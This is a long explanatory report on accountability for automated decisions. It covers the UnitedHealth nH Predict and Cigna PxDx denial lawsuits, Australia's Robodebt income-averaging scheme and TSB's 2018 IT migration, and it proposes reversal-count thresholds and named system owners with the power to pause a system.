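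The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss staff who did not follow it. They say the company knew the tool was inaccurate because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. They also allege that UnitedHealth undermined the appeals process by sending another denial soon after a patient won, and by paying the claim when an appeal neared the final level so that no case could reach a court.

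The "90% error rate" that news reports often attribute to nH Predict is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. If both figures are right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

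UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only doctors can deny care, and that they judge each patient individually without relying on the tool. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. According to the company, the coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the stay is still necessary.

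If the tool predicts that a patient will be ready to leave on day 17, and a coordinator schedules the review for that day, the tool has influenced when anyone considers stopping payment. The doctor may still reach an independent judgement, so this does not prove the plaintiffs' case. Better evidence would be how closely the end of cover followed the predictions, and what happened to staff who departed from them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff with such a target would have a reason to follow the tool even if they had no automation bias.

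The inspector general's figures reflect badly on naviHealth but don't show whether nH Predict led to its denials. In June 2024 naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that members appealed. But UnitedHealth says that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny such requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023. If that is true, something else led to the denials.

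### What the court has decided so far

No court has found that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case, which required him to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) had argued that members must complete the whole Medicare appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge excused them because, if UnitedHealth behaved as they alleged, completing the process was virtually impossible and some patients had suffered harm that a later payment could not undo.

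The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these insurers decide coverage. He or she let the other two, both about breach of contract, proceed because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without judging whether any particular denial was reasonable.

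The *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose and design of nH Predict, though not its source code or data. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff concerned, and who sits on the internal AI Review Board that oversees the tool. The plaintiffs needed more than two years and a court order to get the board members' names. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using both in July 2019, the increase cannot show whether nH Predict was responsible.

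The parties in the case are still gathering evidence. The plaintiffs initially had until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action, which would extend the case to other members (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). At a hearing on 1 September, the court moved that deadline to 14 October and allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar lawsuit because it also used naviHealth.

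### Cigna and the denials that took seconds

Cigna, another large US insurer, is accused of having doctors sign denials without reading the files. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. A system called PxDx let them reject some claims within seconds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. The lawsuit that followed alleges that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

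Cigna has said PxDx is a simple tool, not AI, that checks whether the billing codes for common, low-cost procedures match the patient's diagnosis. It has also said the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. That is an important difference from the nursing cases, although the patient may still have to pay the bill.

Whether PxDx counts as AI has little bearing on whether the doctors' review was real. Nobody can read a medical file in one second. Cigna could argue that a doctor doesn't need to read the file when the codes don't match, but then the matching rule determines the decision, as the threshold did in the loan example.

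No court has ruled on whether Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Rules about who must decide

Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes. They may not rely on an algorithm that ignores these. A physician or another suitably qualified health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said in February 2024 guidance that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care but may not end the care because of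 the prediction alone.

The rule allows UnitedHealth's practice as the company describes it, but not as the plaintiffs do. A doctor's name could appear on the denial in either case, so UnitedHealth, like Uber, needs records of the reviews themselves.

Some states have passed similar laws. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. California has had a similar law since 2025. An insurer would struggle to defend one-second approvals of a batch of denials under either law, but a director with a few minutes per file might still formally comply.

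These state laws probably do not protect Medicare Advantage members. Judge Tunheim held that federal law displaces Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes that require insurers to handle claims by reasonable standards. The ruling does not bind courts in Arizona, but the federal appeals court that covers Arizona has also read the federal law's reach broadly. The contract claims avoid this problem only because UnitedHealth made a promise in its plan documents, and an insurer could leave such a promise out of next year's version. The federal rule would still apply, but members would depend more on CMS to enforce it.

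CMS does not routinely collect the data needed to spot a contractor whose denials insurers almost always reverse. Insurers report totals for each contract, without the type of service or the company that made the decision, so the naviHealth figures exist only because the inspector general's office did a special study of one month. The office recommended that CMS collect these details for every request and address the cause of so many reversals in nursing cases. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. It is running a pilot in 2026 to collect figures by plan and service, and KFF reports that CMS expects to extend the pilot to all plans in 2027.

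## Robodebt: when successful appeals did not reach anyone who would stop the system

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded welfare repayments from about 433,000 people using a calculation the law did not allow. The judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) puts the debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government collected about A$751 million. Hundreds of people challenged their debts before a tribunal, which rejected the calculation and ruled in their favour. The department corrected their cases but kept using the calculation for everyone else.

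The Robodebt scheme used fixed rules that officials had written, not machine learning, so anyone who saw the rules could find the error with a calculator.

### How averaging created a false debt

Australians on income support receive a benefit that depends on their earnings in each fortnight, which they declare to the welfare agency, Centrelink. The tax office has only each employer's total for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

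Suppose a man earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job and claims benefit for the second half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Earnings he declared to Centrelink | No claim, so none | A$0 |

He now appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefit. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so earnings of A$500 would cut it by A$200. Over 13 fortnights, he seems to owe A$2,600. The department also added a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to A$2,860.

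He owes nothing. The employer's total was right, and so were his declarations. Averaging also understated his earnings while he was working, but he claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt. If *b*(*y*) is the benefit due in a fortnight with earnings *y*, the false debt before the penalty is

*n*[*b*(0) − *b*(*ȳ*)],

where *n* is the number of fortnights on benefit without earnings and *ȳ* is the average. Had he earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, averaging would have given the right answer. The method therefore worked for people with steady wages and failed for many casual workers and students.

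Officials had evidence of this before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of them differed. This figure does not show how large the differences were. It comes from a government summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### The recipient had to disprove the debt

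Human Services had matched its records against tax data for years, and it used to investigate when they differed. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to provide exact payment dates. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notifications a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what recipients had to do.

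The man in the example would have needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for six months. His employer might have closed. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter to make people respond online. If he had moved house, he might never have received the letter. In trials in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond, and the department then averaged their earnings.

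Answering could be just as harmful as not answering. Some people confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

A right to correct personal data, such as Colorado's, would not have solved this problem, because the man had no wrong fact to correct. He had to show that the method was wrong, using a notice that did not mention the method. Meanwhile, the department could take money from his current benefit or his tax refund, or send debt collectors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to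 continue.

### Warnings that changed nothing

The first objection came in late 2014, when in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. A brief to the minister in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. By March, officials had removed any mention of averaging from the cabinet proposal, which now said that no legislation was needed and that the way income was assessed would stay the same. Cabinet approved the proposal, which did not mention the legal objection.

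Frontline staff also noticed the errors. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, an internal help desk and her directors that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the secretary of Human Services. The Royal Commission found that the secretary failed to engage with her concerns.

By then newspapers were running many stories about people with false debts, and so many people complained that the department's complaints system struggled to cope. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister, Alan Tudge, and explained the averaging error. Tudge made the online system easier to use and added a manual step before averaging, but he kept both averaging and the burden on recipients. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. Human Services examined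 individual cases after such deaths but did not review how it raised debts.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first supplied a new legal opinion supporting averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the inquiry left critics worse off.

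### What happened after someone won

A recipient could challenge a debt in the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders government decisions. The Royal Commission counted 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as a basis for a debt, and about 114 that accepted it (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). When a recipient won, the appeal worked as a remedy for that person, because Human Services did what the tribunal ordered in that case, such as obtaining other evidence and recalculating the debt.

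In March 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt in law. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. Its lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge the ruling. The department did not appeal, and it did not tell tribunal members in later cases about the ruling. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so later recipients could not cite the ruling.

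Human Services' argument for carrying on was that tribunal members disagreed. But the 114 decisions may not conflict with the other 431, since averaging can be accurate for people with steady earnings. If the department thought the law was unsettled, it could have appealed to the second tier, whose decisions are usually public. In May 2018 an official recommended against appealing one case because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department instead "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to the Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

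Human Services was supposed to refer tribunal decisions to Social Services if they involved a significant legal error, a significant policy issue or likely media attention. The secretary of Social Services had a legal duty to take relevant decisions into account. The Royal Commission found that these rulings met the criteria for referral, but nobody told the secretary about them. Referral depended on Human Services judging that a case was significant, and Human Services had promised the government large savings from the scheme, which was part of a wider package of measures supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

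According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch had not read the main 2017 ruling and said that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. Shared equally, that is about 33 decisions per person, which is manageable even alongside other work. But reading them would not have revealed the pattern unless somebody also recorded why each recipient had won and added up the results.

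A recipient's win could even help the scheme survive. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court, where a judge could have ruled averaging unlawful for everyone. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. Hoping to end the case, Human Services recalculated the debt using other evidence and arrived at zero. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth similarly allege that the insurer paid claims shortly before they could reach a court.

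Human Services did ask the Solicitor-General for advice because of the Masterton case. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged data could not support a debt without evidence of steady earnings. In November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government settled a second case, Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect, and announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

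### Repayments, settlements and findings about individuals

In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$746 million and cancel the unpaid debts based on income averaging. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, with legal costs included.

The Royal Commission then obtained thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first, including up to A$475 million in compensation. About 116,000 people had registered. People who paid unlawful debts can generally receive A$1,750 without proving a loss, while those who paid nothing must show that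 the debt harmed them to receive A$1,000. Eligible people who want more can submit evidence for an individual assessment. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028.

One objector said the settlement again made victims prove their case, even though people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records. The fixed payments partly address this objection, but someone with a serious psychiatric injury still needs evidence to receive more, up to a cap of A$50,000 for the injury itself.

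The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate in June 2024, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It then opened an investigation in April 2025. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while the 2015 cabinet proposal was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

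The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of Human Services. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not admit key statements they had obtained. The investigation focused on the cabinet proposal, the dealings with the Ombudsman and consultants, and legal concerns inside Human Services in 2018, so its findings reveal little about who should have acted on the tribunal's rulings.

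### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission recommended that the agencies identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. A new Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced the old one. Kyrou explains the main changes, as they stood in the bill:

- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases.
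- The president can send an important case to a senior panel, and other members must consider the panel's ruling in similar cases.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications.
- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems and report to Parliament through the attorney-general.

Kyrou thinks these measures would have led the tribunal to deal with Robodebt by March 2017. Publication alone would have made a large difference, because recipients and journalists could have found Carney's ruling. But Kyrou concedes that the department could have avoided a senior panel ruling by offering to settle. The president also has to recognise that a problem is systemic, and can then report it but cannot suspend the programme. Australia now requires agencies to name officials accountable for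 their use of AI, but this helps little if nobody sends those officials the rulings.

Reform of automated decisions has been slower. According to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report published by Tin Tức on 5 November, the Australian government finished consulting on a legal framework in January 2025 but has given no date for a draft. A private member's bill introduced in September 2026 would require agencies to notify people of automated decisions, explain them and offer a review. People who received Robodebt notices already had a right to a review, so these rights would not be enough to stop a similar scheme.

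The same report describes a tool that sets the level of home care for older Australians. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, says that the tool often underestimates people's needs and that assessors are not allowed to adjust its results. An assessor who sees an error cannot correct it and, without an escalation route, can do little about later errors.

### A threshold that would have stopped it

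The Royal Commission's recommendations do not specify how many lost appeals should force an agency to act, so Human Services could treat every loss as an isolated case. A fixed threshold takes that judgement away from the people who run the system, provided somebody counts the losses by cause.

Suppose the invented lender refuses 3,000 loan applicants in a quarter. Ninety of them appeal, and it reverses 16 refusals.

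| Reason for reversal | Number |
|---|---|
| The applicant supplied new evidence about her circumstances | 9 |
| Vendor A's debt figure was out of date | 4 |
| An officer misread a document | 2 |
| The lender mixed up two applicants | 1 |

Four of the sixteen reversals were over vendor A's data and shared a cause that could affect anyone whose debts had recently fallen. A manager who saw only the total, sixteen reversals out of 3,000 refusals, would probably do nothing. The lender might therefore require a review of all similar refusals after three reversals for the same error in one quarter.

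Why three? Assume that isolated mistakes of any one kind normally lead to one reversal every two quarters, an average of 0.5 per quarter. If they occur independently, the chance of three or more in a quarter is

1 − *e*^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%.

A lender that tracks ten kinds of error would then have a false alarm in about 13% of quarters, or roughly once every two years. A threshold of two would cause false alarms in about 61% of quarters, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. A threshold of five would have missed the problem with vendor A. A larger organisation would need different numbers, based on its own history of reversals.

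The count must include cases that the lender settles or quietly corrects before a formal decision. Otherwise the lender could keep the count at zero by giving in to everyone who complains, much as Human Services tried to do with Masterton. The count must also continue after the move to vendor B, because the refused borrower's appeal could be the one that reaches the threshold. Someone outside the team that runs the system should assign the cause of each case. It might be that few people appeal, so the lender also needs to check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, as the Medicare figures suggest.

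One ruling that the method itself is unlawful should be enough to trigger action, because it applies to every case decided the same way. Carney's first decision should therefore have been enough. Even if Human Services had considered it an outlier, the 431 decisions averaged about 15 a quarter over seven years, five times the lender's threshold.

Once the lender reaches the threshold, it searches its records for every refusal that relied on an old debt figure from vendor A. If there are 210, staff obtain current figures and decide those applications again, without waiting for anyone to appeal or find a letter from a creditor. Robodebt made recipients do this work, though they had less information than the department and far less power to obtain it.

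The alert has to go to someone who can suspend the affected part of the system and whose targets do not depend on keeping it running. At the lender, this person could stop automatic refusals based on vendor A's debt data while officers ask applicants for recent statements and other lending continues. Human Services could similarly have paused debts calculated by averaging income and kept collecting those it had confirmed with employers.

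Whoever receives the alert should also have to reply in writing, perhaps within ten working days, and either suspend the process or give reasons for continuing. A reply that rejects a tribunal's reasoning should state whether the organisation will appeal. Senior officials at Human Services never received a planned written brief on the poor results of the 2015 trials. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised or acted on it. The Royal Commission now wants agencies to finalise such drafts within three months or record why they have not.

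The best objection is that Robodebt continued because powerful people wanted it to, and no threshold would have changed their minds. Some of them knew about the legal problem, and the Royal Commission blamed a culture set from the top. Requiring a written answer would still have forced them to choose between stopping and signing a document that the Ombudsman or a court could later demand, even though it would not have made them honest. An official who expects to sign such a document has more reason to ask for proper legal advice. The lender should therefore send a copy of each alert and reply to someone outside the management line, such as its board's risk committee.

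## TSB and the named owner

In April 2018 TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved their accounts to a new computer platform. The platform was ordinary banking software, not AI. Online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all failed to some extent, and the bank took about eight months to fix everything. The rulings against Robodebt never reached an official willing to stop it, but TSB had one executive who answered for both the move and the supplier. He knew about earlier faults and had already helped to postpone the launch once. In 2023 a regulator fined him for relying too heavily on the supplier's assurances.

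### What a senior manager answers for

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to UK banks since 7 March 2016. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual executives responsible for what their banks had done. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers.

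Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they answer for. The bank also keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. Under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, managers must take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements. A manager does not break this rule just because something goes wrong. In the TSB case, the PRA asked whether the executive's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position.

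That executive was Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement made him responsible for TSB's information technology and for designing and managing the migration. He shared responsibility for the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but the relationship with the main supplier was his responsibility. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services and harm customers.

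### A chain of assurances

TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still used Lloyds' computer systems when the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015. Sabadell planned to move TSB to a version of its own platform, which its IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish SABIS company before he joined TSB. The PRA did not criticise this, but a lender choosing someone to check vendor B's claims might hesitate to appoint vendor B's former head.

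SABIS relied on 85 other companies, and TSB had no contracts with them for this work. Eleven of them supplied critical or important functions. In October 2017 TSB's chief risk officer warned the board in a report that the bank still could not see all the risks in SABIS's services, including those from subcontractors.

By then TSB was running a few services on the new platform, such as its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had had problems. A report by Abarca and other executives found that testing had missed some defects and recovery had been too slow. In January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that an April launch would depart from three of the fifteen principles TSB had adopted to make the migration safer.

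| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | SABIS asks its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 | SABIS tells Abarca that it is confident, although one supplier has not replied and some tests are unfinished |
| 10 | The fourth supplier replies, and the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option |
| 12 | TSB gives notice to Lloyds and loses the right to a separate copy of the old platform |
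| 17 | The remaining tests finish, and Abarca attests that SABIS is ready |
| 18 | TSB decides to go ahead |
| 20–22 | TSB migrates its customers |

All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority said that the confirmations and SABIS's letter were partly statements of "good intention or expectations" rather than of completed work. Abarca's attestation covered SABIS in one paragraph, which repeated that SABIS would be ready and added that he was satisfied the bank could rely on this. The board received a 972-page memorandum containing his attestation, but none of its papers included SABIS's letter. The directors therefore relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on its suppliers. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned what the suppliers told it.

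### What he should have checked

The Bank of England said that Abarca did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's ability and capacity, or that it obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. It also said that he did not properly consider whether he needed to investigate further before reassuring the board.

In the 13 days between SABIS's letter and the decision, Abarca could have asked for the suppliers' own letters, the results of the remaining tests and an updated confirmation. He could also have attached SABIS's letter to his attestation so that the directors could see the caveats. These steps might not have prevented the failure, since a second letter could have been as optimistic as the first. A formal reassessment of SABIS in late 2017, based on what had gone wrong with the early services, would probably have done more. The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed to the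 disruption, while the direct causes were mostly problems with configuration, capacity and coding.

TSB's contracts with SABIS also did not excuse him. The PRA held that a bank's actual oversight of a supplier has to match what the contract intends, and that it was not enough for the subcontractors' contracts to conform to its outsourcing rules. A contract that promises a lender access to old credit files is worth having, but by the same reasoning the named owner would still need to open some of them.

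The PRA set the fine at 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600. He paid £81,620 because he settled early. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The case was its first action for a breach of the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023).

The two regulators had already jointly fined TSB itself £48.65 million, and the bank had paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The article also gives the number of affected customers as 5.2 million, but that was roughly the bank's entire customer base, and the PRA's figure is 1.9 million.

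### The powers an owner needs

Abarca's case shows how precisely a company can define one person's responsibility for a technology. A company needs to define the responsibility of an AI system's owner just as precisely, and to give the owner some powers over individual decisions that a chief information officer may not have.

The owner must be able to pause all or part of the system without first persuading a committee. The owner must also be able to have past decisions reopened, such as the invented lender's 210 refusals that relied on old debt figures.

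Redoing them costs money. If each takes 45 minutes, the lender needs about 158 hours, or roughly four weeks of one loan officer's time. An owner without a budget would have to ask another manager for those weeks, and that manager may prefer to spend them on new loans.

The owner should also be able to refuse a change of vendor while the lender can still keep its current one. TSB gave up its fallback option on 12 April, six days before its final decision to migrate. After the migration, returning to the old platform was practically impossible. The lender may lose its own fallback on the day it gives vendor A notice, well before vendor B's model scores its first applicant, so the owner should approve the change before the lender gives that notice.

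Someone must also hold the role through holidays, resignations and reorganisations. A deputy should have the same power to pause the system when the owner is away. When the owner leaves, the job should pass the same day to a successor or, if there isn't one yet, to the owner's manager. The handover should cover open appeals, known faults and promises the vendor has not kept. Abarca gave up his senior management function in August 2019, and the PRA fined him in April 2023 for his conduct in the role. A regulator can pursue a former manager, but a refused borrower needs someone who can act now. The lender should keep an owner for vendor A's decisions for as long as people can challenge them, even after the contract has ended.

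A register should record the system, the vendor, the owner, the deputy and the dates each took over. Old entries need to stay in it, since an appeal may concern a decision made two owners ago. The address in a refusal notice should belong to the role, not a person, so that the applicant's letter still arrives if the owner has resigned.

Finally, the owner needs evidence of the steps they took. A signed statement of satisfaction, like Abarca's, is poor evidence because it records a conclusion without the checking behind it. A better entry would record that vendor A promised monthly updates of its debt data, that the owner compared 50 files with the borrowers' own statements and found that six were over two months old, and that the owner then stopped the automatic refusals. It would take a few minutes to write and would protect an honest owner if something went wrong later.

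### Jobs that look similar

An organisation may believe its system has an owner because several people are involved with it. At the lender, each would handle a different part of the applicant's case.

| Role | What this person does | Why the owner's job is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Decides whether vendor A's debt data are fit to use and whether to reopen other refusals | |
| Case reviewer | Decides whether the lender was right to refuse this applicant | A reviewer should not be judging a system that he or she is responsible for |
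| Data protection officer | Advises the lender on her data rights and monitors whether it respects them | The GDPR forbids giving this officer other duties that conflict with the role |
| Chief AI officer | Sets rules for all the lender's AI systems | In a large firm, this person cannot know the faults of every system |
| Vendor's contact | Answers questions about the model and its data | This person works for the vendor and may be unreachable once the contract ends |

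A small lender with two models could reasonably let its chief AI officer own both. The owner should not also be the reviewer or the data protection officer, because either of them may have to conclude that the owner was wrong.

### Australia's accountable officials

Australia now requires government agencies to name people at two levels. The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It applies, with some exceptions, to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments.

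Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, an accountable official is responsible for implementing the policy across an agency and must tell the Digital Transformation Agency about high-risk uses of AI. An accountable use case owner is responsible for one use and must assess its impact, monitor it, repeat the assessment when necessary and take extra measures if the risk is high.

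The use case owner is the closer match to the named owner described above. The agency must enter the owner's name and email address in an internal register, along with the system's purpose, its risk ratings and whether it is in development, in operation or retired. Entries for high-risk systems must also include the dates of the last and next reviews. Agencies send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, so someone outside the agency can notice if a name is missing.

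The standard does not give the use case owner the power to pause the system, reverse its decisions or spend money on reviewing them. It also does not require a deputy. An agency may split the role between, for example, its business and technology teams, and owners may delegate their tasks. Splitting the role makes sense when nobody understands both the policy and the software, but it can leave unclear who decides when the two teams disagree.

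The Digital Transformation Agency has described such a split in its own organisation, where a system owner and an executive sponsor share responsibility for each use of AI. One simple solution would be to let either of them pause the system but require both to agree to restart it.

### The American memorandum

The Executive Office of the President's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires every US federal agency to have a chief AI officer. The agency must notify the White House budget office within 30 days if that person changes or the post falls vacant. Chief AI officers both promote the use of AI and oversee its risks, and these duties could conflict when a popular system turns out to be faulty.

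The strictest duties concern "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as credit, housing and jobs. Before using such a system, the agency must assess its impact and have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must then sign. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and, when appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the chief AI officer has granted a waiver. The officer cannot delegate the power to grant one.

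The signature links a named official to each high-impact system, and the duty to stop is firmer than anything in the Australian standard. But the official signs before the system goes into use, much as Abarca did before the migration. The memorandum does not require that official to answer for the system two years later or to have a successor. It encourages agencies to choose someone who is accountable for the results of the programme that uses the AI. This person has the knowledge and authority to fix problems, but may also have targets that depend on the system.

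Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact systems in use and withdrew or retired four others. The State Department's published inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. NASA said it had the proper safeguards for its only high-impact system, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

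An agency can also avoid these duties by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The memorandum presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If an agency follows that advice, a rejected applicant cannot count on the memorandum's human review, and no official has to sign for the risk.

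Robodebt would probably have fallen outside both governments' rules. The American definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Australian register lists four types of technology, including machine learning and generative AI, and none of them covers Robodebt's method of dividing annual income by 26. An organisation that wants an owner for every system that could harm people should therefore base its register on the decisions its software affects.

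### UK regulators on senior managers and AI

The House of Commons Treasury Committee began an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). The committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what would happen. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that could harm customers.

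The regulators say the existing regime already covers AI. In its response to the Committee, the FCA pointed to a 2024 document explaining how the Senior Managers Regime and its consumer protection rules apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA also agreed in March 2026 to share examples of good and poor practice, which it published on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026).

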